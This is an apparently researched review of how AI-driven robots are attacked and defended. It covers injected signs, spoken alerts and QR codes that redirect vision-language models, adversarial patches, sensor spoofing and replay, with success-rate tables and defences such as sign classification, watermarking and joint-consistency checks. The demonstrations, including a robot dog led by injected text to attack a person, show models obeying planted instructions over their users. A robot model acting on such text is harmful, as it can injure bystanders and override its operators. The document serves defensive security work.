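English signs worked best. For GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 98 per cent in English to between 19 and 24 per cent in Chinese, French and Spanish, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 95 to 87 or 88 per cent. Burbano and colleagues also report successful signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so an attacker might choose a language that bystanders can't read.

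### Do newer models still follow signs?

The models in these two studies are now old. Besides GPT-4o, Ling and colleagues tested models from the Gemini 1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 families. *Devil in the Lens* (Yaxin Li, Hao Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, some of them newer, on more than 200 photographs taken through smart glasses. Nothing moved in these tests, but the models had to interpret real rooms containing printed words and advise the wearer. The table covers two of the six tasks, in which the sign was meant to make the model give the wrong direction to an exit or describe stairs ahead as flat ground.

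| Model | Wrong exit direction | Stairs described as flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% |

These results come from well-lit photographs taken within 2 m of the sign. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 60 per cent in real-world settings, which doesn't match the 100 per cent results. Newer models were not consistently safer, as the two Gemini models show, and the larger Qwen3 model was more vulnerable than the smaller one. Greater distance weakened the attack here too. Across all tasks, its success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67 per cent at 1 m to 29 per cent at 2.5 m.

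The results for GPT-4o depend heavily on the experiment. In navigation tasks, the attack worked 95 per cent of the time in the study by Ling and colleagues but never in the study by Yaxin Li's group. The two studies used different signs, prompts and definitions of success. Yaxin Li's group counted a wrong direction as a success only if the model did not explicitly attribute it to the sign. Comparing a new model's result in one study with an old model's result in another is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

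*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 among the models it tests. The models had to judge whether a picture was real or AI-generated after misleading text had been digitally added to it. Written instructions fooled them more often than random text of the same length and style, so the meaning of the text had an effect beyond covering part of the picture. The task is far from robotics, but it shows that models newer than those from 2024 still have this weakness. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, and attackers' low success rates against it in software tests don't show how it would respond to a sign.

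### Why a robot can't ignore every sign

Telling a robot to ignore all text in its surroundings would stop many of these attacks, but it would also make the robot ignore a genuine "Do Not Enter" sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem trust-boundary confusion. The robot has to follow some signs and ignore others, although all of them reach it as pixels with no record of who put them there. An instruction to turn right could direct a car around a roadblock, apply only to a car park, or lead the car off a cliff.

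Chang and colleagues call a sign helpful if following it produces a plan that meets the safety rules, even if the plan overrides the user's instruction. They call it misleading if following it makes the plan depart from that instruction or break a safety rule. These definitions overlap. If a user tells a car to drive ahead and a "Road Closed" sign makes it stop, the sign is helpful because the plan is safe, and misleading because the plan departs from the instruction. The researchers avoided this problem in their experiments by checking every example by hand, which a robot on the road can't do.

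The tests covered seven models and two tasks, editing images and planning household actions such as putting a credit card on a shelf. Each picture had a helpful or misleading written instruction added in its corner. *CHAI* mostly asked a model what to do in a scene, but these tests also included a user's order that conflicted with the written instruction. A model counted as following the text if its plan moved closer to the text's goal than to the user's.

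Most models could read the added text in more than 80 per cent of cases, but they did not always use it. GPT-5 usually ignored it when planning. The other models varied in how much they followed it, and most followed misleading text more often than helpful text, especially in the household task.

The proposed defence calls the model three times. The first call lists every piece of text and symbol in the picture. The second compares the list with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, then classifies the text as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following the sign if it is helpful and the user if it is not. The table shows how often each model followed each kind of text with and without the defence. The scores appear to come from the image-editing task, where helpful text included copyright notices.

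| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 38.0% |

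Without the defence, GPT-5 would get a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks, although it missed nearly every useful warning. Similarly, in tests on GPT-4o, a filter that removed all written instructions cut the success of both misleading and helpful text to zero.

The researchers also tested each part of the defence separately. When the model listed the text but did not judge it, the rate at which it followed misleading text rose from 5.5 to 36.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.5 to 29.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Drawing these two models' attention to the words made them more likely to follow them, which is further evidence that the failure lies in how much authority the models give the words.

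Attacks that contain no text needed a different defence. Chang and colleagues computed faint noise that made an image-editing agent running on Qwen follow a misleading goal in 94 per cent of cases. Their three-call defence lowered the success rate only to 56 per cent, because there was no readable instruction to judge. Compressing the image as a JPEG lowered it to less than 4 per cent. The attacker needed full access to the model, and the noise hardly ever worked on GPT-4o.

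There is much less evidence that the defence works on robots. In one demonstration, a robot arm running on GPT-4o moved a toy despite a handwritten warning that its paint was wet, but raised an alert when the defence was in place. In another, the defence stopped words in an artwork from distracting the arm. The driving examples used edited street photographs. These are single demonstrations, so they give no success rate. The defence's three model calls may also take too long for a moving car.

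A forged safety notice is harder to handle, because the judging step can check the wording and the scene but not who wrote the notice. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) examines a spoken version, in which an attacker plays a false safety alert and the robot halts. Instructing the robot to ignore such alerts would also weaken its response to real ones.

The cost of a mistake depends on what the sign asks for. Let $p$ be the chance that a sign is genuine, $C_i$ the cost of ignoring a genuine sign and $C_o$ the cost of obeying a forged one. Obeying costs less on average when

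$$p > \frac{C_o}{C_i + C_o}.$$

Suppose a collision does 100 units of harm and a delay does 1. For a "Do Not Enter" sign, $C_i$ is 100 and $C_o$ is 1, so a robot should obey even if the chance that the sign is genuine is just above 1 per cent. For a sign telling it to drive through a crossing, the values are reversed and the chance would have to exceed 99 per cent. An attacker could still exploit the cautious rule by putting up enough "Do Not Enter" signs to stop the robots from working.

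Burbano and colleagues note that authenticating instructions could work in a household with a known set of people, but not on a public street, where a road worker the robot has never met may need to stop it.

### Is a web agent's problem easier?

Chang and colleagues contrast robots with text-based agents, whose developers can often separate the system prompt from web data. A software agent looking up how to store medicine can ignore an order on the page to email the user's contacts, with no loss to the user. But signs in a building are meant for anyone who passes, and some apply to people whatever their task.

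The contrast is weaker when the web agent has to act. To book an appointment, it must follow the page's directions about which form to complete. If a page warns that deleting files is permanent, the agent should probably ask before deleting them. The separation between prompts and web data is also imperfect, and a robot's software can label text from signs as outside data, as the three-call defence does.

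A more lasting difference is whose interests the instructions protect. Most directions on a web page matter only as steps in the user's task, so the agent can use the user's request to help decide which to follow. A safety sign may be there to protect other people from harm the task could cause. A robot delivering medicine can't tell from its owner's request whether a corridor marked closed is dangerous, and it could injure someone by ignoring the sign.

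A secure web connection identifies the site a page came from, though not who wrote a comment on it, whereas a paper sign usually carries no proof of origin. But a robot can often check a sign against its surroundings, for example by looking for a barrier beside a "Road Closed" notice or for people on a roof that a sign describes as safe. In a demonstration by Chang and colleagues, an unprotected model chose a crowded roof because a sign described it as safe, while the same model with their defence compared the sign with the people in view and chose the other roof.

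## How should the threat models differ?

A threat model describes the attackers a developer plans for, including where they can go, what they know and what they want. The table compares the three classes of attack on nine points. Entries marked with an asterisk rest on judgement, and the other entries follow from published threat models or experiments.

| | False observation | True observation given undue authority | Digital text given undue authority |
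|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | In view for a patch; from 2 cm to 110 m for signals sent to microphones and lidars | Close enough for the robot to read the sign | None needed |
| Access | The scene, or a clear path to the sensor | A place where the robot will look | A page, message or file that the robot will read |
| Knowledge of the model | None for a lamp or a strong signal; full for a patch that chooses a new task | Little, though trying signs on the same model helps | Little |
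| Chances to retry | Many for a signal*; a new patch needs computing and printing | One each time a robot passes*; a new sign is cheap* | Many, from anywhere |
| Robots reached | Those in view or in range* | Those that pass the sign* | All that read the text* |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the patch or switches off the signal | Until someone removes the sign | Until someone corrects the source, or longer if the robot saves it |
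| Visibility to bystanders | Patches visible but sometimes disguised; ultrasound inaudible | Readable by anyone who knows the language | Usually none* |
| Traceability | A patch stays behind as evidence*; a signal may leave only bad readings | The sign and the camera image remain*, without the author's name | Good if the robot records its sources*; the author may be anonymous* |
| Precision of the attacker's goal | Usually failure or a stop, occasionally a chosen task | A chosen answer or action | Any task that the robot has the skills for* |

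False observations have the widest range of entries because they include both an ordinary lamp and a laser that follows a moving lidar. Forged sensor data is an exception to the first two rows. In Dorzhiev's test, the attacker needed a program on the robot's network but did not have to go near the robot.

Ling and colleagues found with a real vehicle that signs work mainly over short distances. An attacker who plants text in a document isn't limited by distance and may need little skill. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Or Yair and Stav Cohen demonstrated 15 attacks on Google's office assistant, described in Expert Insights' *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*. They showed that a calendar invitation could change the assistant's behaviour, and they reject the idea that such attacks require expertise, large computers or access to the model's parameters.

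Retries matter because success rates rise with the number of attempts. An attacker who edits a web page can try again remotely, while one who uses a physical sign has to wait for the robot to pass and risks being seen each time they replace the sign. An attacker with an ultrasound device could try repeatedly during one encounter, but only while the robot stays in range.

Whether investigators can trace an attack depends on what the robot stores. A saved camera image can prove that a sign was there, and a log can show which page supplied an instruction. Feng and colleagues observed that after a false lidar reading, investigators may not be able to tell whether a laser or a chance reflection caused it. Even good records of a digital attack may lead only to an anonymous account.

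An imprecise attack is enough for someone who only wants the robot to stop. Liu and colleagues treat availability as a separate security goal, and argue that disabling a robot at a critical moment can be as serious as making it act dangerously. Most patches are imprecise, which therefore protects a robot from theft or misuse better than from sabotage.

### Why a 1 per cent attack can affect more robots than an 80 per cent one

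Researchers usually measure an attack on one robot or one model, but an operator with a fleet also needs to know how many robots will meet it. In an invented example, 2,000 robots read a poisoned document that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and five robots pass a sign that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If $N$ is the number of robots, $m$ the number of times each one meets the attack, $p$ the chance of success each time and $s$ the harm from one success, the expected harm is

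$$H = N \cdot m \cdot p \cdot s.$$

If each robot encounters each attack once and each success causes one unit of harm, the document causes 20 units and the sign causes 4. The sign is the worse threat if each of its successes does more than five times as much harm as one of the document's. This could happen if the document sends a robot to the wrong address but the sign sends it into traffic.

Repeated encounters can also reverse which attack succeeds more often. If the operator deletes the document after each of the 2,000 robots has read it once, but each of the five robots near the sign passes it ten times, the sign succeeds 40 times on average and the document 20. The attacker may also be able to rewrite the document. If they try ten versions, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance with each robot, about 191 of the 2,000 robots will obey at least once.

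Robots in a fleet often run the same model, so their failures may not be independent. In a fleet of 2,000, a 1 per cent success rate could mean that about 20 robots obey each document, or that one document in a hundred makes all 2,000 obey. The average is the same, but an operator who can collect 20 stranded robots may be unable to collect 2,000. Dorzhiev's results suggest that the second pattern is possible, since most of the attack texts he tried worked on a given model either every time or never.

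A flaw in Shark's robot vacuums shows how far an attack on a shared service could extend. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an attacker could extract a digital certificate from one vacuum and use it to send commands to others in the same cloud region. In 24 hours, the researcher who found the flaw saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He took control only of a second vacuum that he owned, and the company fixed the flaw in July 2026. Although the flaw involved neither a language model nor a deceived sensor, a poisoned document on a service that many robots consult could have similar reach.

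An attack that starts near one robot can also spread to others. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a Bluetooth flaw in four robot models from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. Researchers said that an infected robot could automatically take over others within Bluetooth range. If robots share text or memory, words that one robot reads on a sign could also reach robots that never saw it.

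### What has happened outside research papers

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively using only input to its standard camera and microphone. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the tests used two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. In one test, phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context and could lead it to choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, a QR code contained an instruction for the robot to run up to a person and jump.

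BT6 called the method kinetic prompt injection. Some of the failures BT6 described could outlast the sign or sound that caused them, because the robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted later commands. The team also found a command that turns off obstacle avoidance and, in the robot's firmware, a skill for attacking people. An injected instruction can do more harm on a robot with such functions. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

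A printed flyer had a similar effect at a security conference in Taiwan earlier that year. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a robot dog that researchers from the security company VicOne had trained to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and take a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. When they held a flyer with large words about fighting in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. The words may have caused the change, but the report mentions no trial with a harmless flyer, and covering the picture could also have confused a model trained to recognize only a few images.

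Prompt injection can also be one step in an ordinary computer attack. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's (CCC) 2025 congress, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported injecting prompts into the AI agent on Unitree robots and gaining the ability to run their own code with full privileges. The CCC's page for the talk adds that their methods, combined with a flaw in the company's cloud service, could give an attacker complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. An attacker with that control no longer needs the language model to follow injected instructions.

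Those were demonstrations by researchers, but malicious attackers have hijacked robots too. In the best-known case, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities in 2024. Deccan Herald reports that one chased its owner's dog and another shouted racial slurs. The company attributed the attacks to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. The attacks involved neither prompt injection nor a deceived sensor. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), a partly machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, counts the vacuum as an AI-driven system because it navigates autonomously.

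There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attack on an AI-driven robot using a patch, a spoofed signal or injected text. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because an owner could easily mistake such an attack for a malfunction.

Satellite positioning is a partial exception. Jamming and false signals already disrupt ships and aircraft near conflict zones. Feng and colleagues warn that false signals can also corrupt a robot's estimate of its position and lead to unsafe navigation. This interference can affect every receiver in range, so a delivery robot could get lost even if nobody targeted it.

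Conventional software flaws are much better documented. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and that only eight required touching the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker on the network could exploit 167 without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix. The figures count disclosed flaws and don't measure how often criminals use them, but they give operators good reason to secure networks and accounts before defending sensors against lasers.

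### Which attackers should an operator plan for?

How the threat models should differ depends on where the robot works. One example is a delivery robot that travels along a public pavement at walking pace, takes instructions from customers through an app and uses a cloud service. A contrasting example is an arm that packs parts inside a locked factory cell, reads labels on incoming boxes and receives work orders from the factory's computers. The recommendations in this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

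| Attacker | Delivery robot | Factory arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by with a sign, lamp or loudspeaker | Assume | Set aside |
| Customer or supplier who writes text that the robot reads | Assume | Assume |
| Intruder on the network or in a cloud account | Assume | Assume |
| Employee or contractor with access to the robot | Assume at the depot | Assume |
| Source of satellite interference | Assume if the robot navigates by satellite | Set aside |
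| Expert with a patch computed for the robot's model | Assume if the model is public or closely related to a public one | Set aside, except for insiders and suppliers of parts |
| Expert with a laser that tracks the lidar | Set aside at first | Set aside |

Anyone can approach a robot on the pavement, and an attack may need only a few words. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal made robots' models halt or interrupt their work by adding false alerts of one to five tokens to the audio input. A prankster could play such alerts through a loudspeaker.

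A passer-by can stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it, so an attack that halts one robot for a minute adds little to what people can already do. The operator should give more weight to attacks that send the robot into a road, make it hand a parcel to the wrong person, or stop many robots at once. A false alert from a hidden loudspeaker on a busy route could stop many robots without anyone standing in their way.

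A customer's delivery note deserves attention even if it reaches only one robot. The note has to influence some of the robot's behavior, such as which door it goes to, but should not affect other behavior, such as whether the robot stops for pedestrians. A false entry in a map service is a rarer threat but could affect far more robots, because every robot on the route may use it.

The operator can postpone defences against a tracking laser because the attack requires specialist equipment and a clear line of sight to the sensor, and a slow robot has time to take more readings. That reasoning would fail for a vehicle moving at 60 km/h, the speed at which Sato's team hid a pedestrian from a car's lidar. It would also fail if the robot carried something valuable enough to attract a well-equipped thief.

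The locked cell around the factory arm keeps out passers-by, but an attacker can still get text into it without passing the fence, either on a supplier's label on a box or as an instruction planted in a work order. The experiments with falsified industrial documents show that the work-order route is realistic for software agents.

Replay attacks deserve more attention for a factory arm than for a robot on the pavement, because the arm's readings change so little from one cycle to the next that recorded ones can pass for live ones. Insiders are another concern, because a maintenance contractor may have permission to enter the cell, connect a laptop and change settings.

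The arm's operator can exclude light and sound attacks from outside only if the building blocks them. Sugawara's team sent laser commands through closed windows, so the operator needs to reassess any cell with a microphone near a window. While the gate is locked, a misdirected arm mainly endangers products and equipment, but the same movement could injure someone during maintenance.

### What European law requires

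Two European Union laws set security duties for the makers of such robots, and neither separates physical attacks from digital ones. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to products with digital elements. According to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it covers a product if the maker intends, or could reasonably expect, that people will connect it to another device or a network, even indirectly. A delivery robot that relies on a cloud service would meet that test, and so would a networked factory arm. The act also covers components sold separately and some remote data processing.

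The connection brings the whole product under the act, but it is less clear whether the maker must treat a robot's tendency to obey signs as a security vulnerability. A flaw that lets a stranger log in clearly counts as one. If a robot reads a note through a working camera and follows it, the maker has no faulty connection or stolen password to report, although the consequences may be the same.

The act's obligations take effect in stages. The reporting obligations took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices* says the remaining obligations take effect in December 2027, and IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machinery compliance, specifies 11 December.

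The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions identifies two cybersecurity provisions in the regulation's Annex III, which are section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, and section 1.2.1(f), on the safety and reliability of control systems. Section 1.1.9 mainly concerns connected devices, software and data, so it fits digital tampering better than a misleading pattern on a box. But section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. This wording doesn't specify how an attack is delivered, so it could cover a laser or a sign. Its reach will depend on which attacks regulators consider foreseeable. The public demonstrations make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a hostile sign was unforeseeable.

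The regulation should also make some attacks easier to trace. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* explains that machines sold from that date must identify the software they need to operate safely and record evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised ones. In the factory cell, this record could expose a contractor who changed the arm's software. It would not reveal a sign, a patch or a false signal, because none of these changes the software.

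In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine builders asked for the regulation's cybersecurity provisions to start later. IBF Solutions says they wanted the same date as for the Cyber Resilience Act. Regulation 2026/1744 later amended the Machinery Regulation, but a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on that amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date for the regulation as a whole.

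The amendment also changes how the EU's AI Act applies to machines. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers moved machinery to a different part of the act's list of product laws to avoid overlapping requirements. Robot makers will therefore have to follow mainly machinery law for AI inside a machine.

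## Which defences protect what the sensors report?

Encryption and digital signatures protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, gives the example of an attacker who heats a temperature sensor. The sensor measures its own temperature correctly and can sign the result, but the reading is wrong for the rest of the room. A defender therefore has to keep the false signal out of the sensor or find other evidence against the reading. If neither works, the model has to act correctly on bad data.

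### Shields, filters and sensors that check their own echo

A shield works best against energy the sensor isn't meant to measure. Metal around a camera's cable weakens the interference that scrambles rows of the image, and an opaque cover that lets air through can protect a microphone from lasers. But no shield can block a projected image or a recorded voice, because a lens has to admit light and a microphone has to admit sound.

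Filters have a similar limit. A lidar's optical filter blocks most sunlight by passing only light close to the colour of the lidar's own laser, so it also passes an attacker's laser of that colour. In a microphone, the filter has to come before the amplifier, because once amplified, an ultrasound command looks like ordinary speech.

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic rangefinders send out a signal and measure its echo, so they can check whether an echo came from their own signal, which cameras and microphones can't do. The sensor varies the timing or pattern of its pulses unpredictably and rejects echoes that don't match. It can also skip a pulse at random and listen, because any signal that arrives then must come from another source. If a lidar skipped one pulse in a hundred while an attacker fired continuously, the chance of at least one skip in the first 500 pulses would be over 99 per cent.

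An attacker who can detect each pulse and respond to it fast enough would pass both checks. The checks also can't recover a reflection that stronger light has masked, which is how Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from newer lidars. An alarm could make the car slow down, but it wouldn't show where the pedestrian was.

### How a replay passes the usual test

A machine that sends out no signal can still test its sensors by moving slightly and checking its readings for the effect. Control engineers developed this method to counter replay attacks. Weerakkody and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that used a replay to help hide its attacks on uranium centrifuges in Iran.

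Take a motor that a controller holds at a steady speed. In a simplified model, the next sensor reading is

$$y_{k+1} = a\,y_k + b\,u_k + w_k.$$

Here $y_k$ is the reading at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command to the motor, $a$ and $b$ describe how the motor responds, and $w_k$ is a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$. The controller computes each command from the current reading, $u_k = L\,y_k$. The monitoring software predicts the next reading and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The difference is the residual:

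$$r_{k+1} = y_{k+1} - (a\,y_k + b\,u_k).$$

In normal operation the residual is just the disturbance $w_k$. The usual test adds up the last $T$ squared residuals and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold $\eta$:

$$g_k = \sum_{i=k-T+1}^{k} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2} > \eta.$$

Each term averages 1, so without an attack the total averages $T$. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

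Now an attacker replaces the live readings with a recording, $y'$. The controller reacts to the recorded readings as it did when they were new, so $u_k = L\,y'_k$, and the residual becomes

$$r_{k+1} = y'_{k+1} - (a + bL)\,y'_k = w'_k.$$

The disturbance is from the day of the recording, but it has the same statistics as a new one. The test therefore raises no more alarms than usual while the attacker sends the motor other commands.

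Many controllers first estimate the machine's state from noisy readings. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that, for these controllers, the detection rate under replay falls to the false-alarm rate if errors die out in the combined estimator and controller. If the errors grow, the test eventually detects the replay.

### Physical watermarking and its cost

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009, now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random amount $\Delta u_k$ to every command. The recording contains the motor's response to the old amounts, $\Delta u'_k$, but the software predicts a response to the new ones. Under replay the residual is therefore

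$$r_{k+1} = w'_k + b\,(\Delta u'_k - \Delta u_k), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(r_{k+1}) = \sigma^2 + 2b^2 Q,$$

where $Q$ is the variance of the random additions. Suppose $b^2Q$ is half of $\sigma^2$ and the test uses ten readings. A replay then doubles the average total from 10 to 20. With a threshold that gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the test would detect the replay in about 52 per cent of ten-reading windows, compared with 5 per cent without the watermark.

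The random additions also disturb the motor when nobody is attacking it. Engineers often score a controller by a cost that combines errors with control effort. For this simple machine, the formula that Liu, Mo and Johansson give for the added cost becomes

$$\Delta J = (V + b^2 S)\,Q,$$

where $V$ is the weight on control effort and $S$ measures how much a disturbance costs later. Cost and detection both rise with $Q$, so a designer has to choose between them. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a system of linked water tanks, and their demonstration of a watermark under replay raised the control cost by 30 per cent. On a robot arm, the equivalent would be a slightly unsteady hand.

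Some later designs apply the watermark only periodically. Another watermarks the sensor's output instead of the motor command, so it does not reduce control performance. It can detect a replay on the network, but not a false signal that enters before the sensor, because the system watermarks that signal like any other reading.

Watermarking relies on the attacker being unable to read the live commands. It also fails against some attackers who know the machine's equations well enough to keep the residual small whatever the watermark. Watermarking would be harder for a kitchen robot, because its software would have to predict how a small movement changes a camera image, though even a rough prediction might expose a looped video.

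### Comparing independent sensors

Comparing two sensors can expose a false reading if the attacker has fooled only one of them, but the robot also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool a camera and a lidar independently, each 30 per cent of the time. If the robot stops when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to hide a real obstacle, which works 9 per cent of the time. To invent an obstacle, the attacker must fool at least one, which works 51 per cent of the time. If the robot stops only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding one works 51 per cent of the time and inventing one works 9 per cent of the time.

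It is hard to make sensors independent of each other. Two cameras may film the same adversarial patch, and a program that can forge one sensor's messages on the robot's network may be able to forge the other's. Sensors of different kinds are harder to fool together, but fewer of their measurements can be compared. A lidar can measure the shape of the medicine box, but that measurement can't show that a sticker has made the vision model label the box as a spoiled carton.

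A model that takes in several camera views doesn't necessarily check them against each other. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). The attacker needs access only to the parts of the model that encode images and text. The patch shifts the encoded image away from its normal value and weakens the match between the image and the instruction.

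In simulation, the EDPA attack made OpenVLA, which uses one camera, fail every trial. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which also use a wrist camera, failed 64.8 and 46.1 per cent of trials on average, even though the attack placed a separate patch in each view. Xu's team suggest that the extra view may help, but acknowledge that the models differ in other ways. The advantage also depends on the attack. Yin and Zhang (2026) used a stronger patch in *VLAGuard* and raised the failure rates to 97.7 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 62.6 per cent for π0.

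### Checking the camera against the robot's joints

Sensors in a robot arm's joints measure the arm's position without using the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* introduces a defence that uses these readings to check what the model sees. Many patches that work across tasks disturb the model's view of its own arm, and a printed patch can't change the joint readings.

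The software first calculates where the arm should appear in the image, using the joint positions, the arm's shape and the camera's known position. It then divides the image into tiles and measures how closely the model's features in each tile resemble those of a robot. If $\pi_k$ is tile $k$'s share of the robot-like evidence and $d_k$ is its distance from the expected arm, the mismatch is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}.$$

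If 90 per cent of the evidence lay on the arm and 10 per cent on a patch 100 pixels away, $D$ would be about 32 pixels. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software finds the tiles outside the arm that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the model from using them. It keeps removing tiles until the mismatch is small enough or it reaches a limit.

University of Arizona researchers tested their defence on a real arm running OpenVLA, which had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the software detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. Removing the suspicious tiles restored most of the lost performance, at least for this one task and patch. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have flagged all 20 attacked trials, so the simulations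 give better evidence that this one can tell attacks from ordinary scenes.

In those simulations, the team compared the defence with five detectors that use only the image. The table shows scores for OpenVLA. A score of 1 means the detector always ranks an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column covers an attack that adds a natural-looking second robot arm to the image.

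| Detector | What it looks for | Seven patch attacks | Second arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | Features unlike those of normal images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Feature Squeezing | Predictions that change when the image is altered | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.53 |
| ARMOR | Unusual patterns of attention in the model | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Jedi | Unusually complex texture | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.50 |
| LGS | Sharp local changes in the image | 0.38 to 0.93 | 0.50 |
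| Joint consistency | Robot-like features away from the real arm | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.97 |

Most of the older detectors did well on patches but did not detect natural-looking attacks. On π0, Deep kNN did slightly better than the joint check against ordinary patches but much worse against the second arm.

A defence with a high score can still raise too many false alarms in practice. If one clean image in 1,000 triggered an alarm, a robot that checked five images a second would have a false alarm about every three minutes. The team used 280 clean images from each task suite, too few to measure so low a rate reliably. When they ran whole tasks without an attack, however, the defence changed success rates by no more than three percentage points.

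### Does it work against an attacker who knows about it?

The Arizona team tested this only in simulation, with one attack method on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite. In one version, the attacker tried to leave the model's features for the robot intact. In the other, the attacker knew the whole detection method and designed the patch to keep the mismatch $D$ low while still disrupting the arm. When the attacker put little weight on avoiding detection, the patches still worked but set off the detector. With more weight on it, they were harder to detect but did about as little harm as random noise.

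These results suggest that this kind of patch depends on the disturbance the detector measures. They don't rule out an attack that leaves the robot's view of its own arm alone. The Arizona team acknowledge that an attack on how the model perceives objects could do this. The sticker on the medicine box is such a case, because the robot would pick up the wrong thing while its arm appeared exactly where its joints put it.

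The check also relies on untampered joint readings and an accurately calibrated camera. Someone who can forge messages inside the robot could falsify the joint positions too. A camera in a walking robot's head would need its position updated constantly. The check also has little data to use when the arm is out of view.

### A guarantee for patches up to a fixed size

Detectors may miss a patch unlike any their designers tried. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that covers every patch up to a stated size, whatever its pattern. Earlier proofs applied to labels, which either match or don't. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to robot movements, which can differ slightly and still do the same job.

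Their software covers part of the image with a blank square and runs the model, then repeats this with the square in other positions. The positions overlap so that at least one square completely hides any patch of side $P$ or less. This requires

$$P \le M - s + 1,$$

where $M$ is the side of the square and $s$ the step between positions, all in pixels.

The patch's position is unknown, so the software adds a second square. It compares the movement the model outputs with only the first square in place to the movements it outputs with the second square added at each position in turn. If all of these are close enough to the first movement, the robot carries out the first movement. At least one of the second squares must have hidden the patch, so the movement is close to one that the patch couldn't have influenced. If no position of the first square passes this test, the robot acts without a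 certificate.

The table shows average results in simulation. A certified success is a completed task in which every decision passed the check. The texture attacks cover the surface of an object in the scene.

| Model | Patch: completed | Patch: certified | Texture: completed | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
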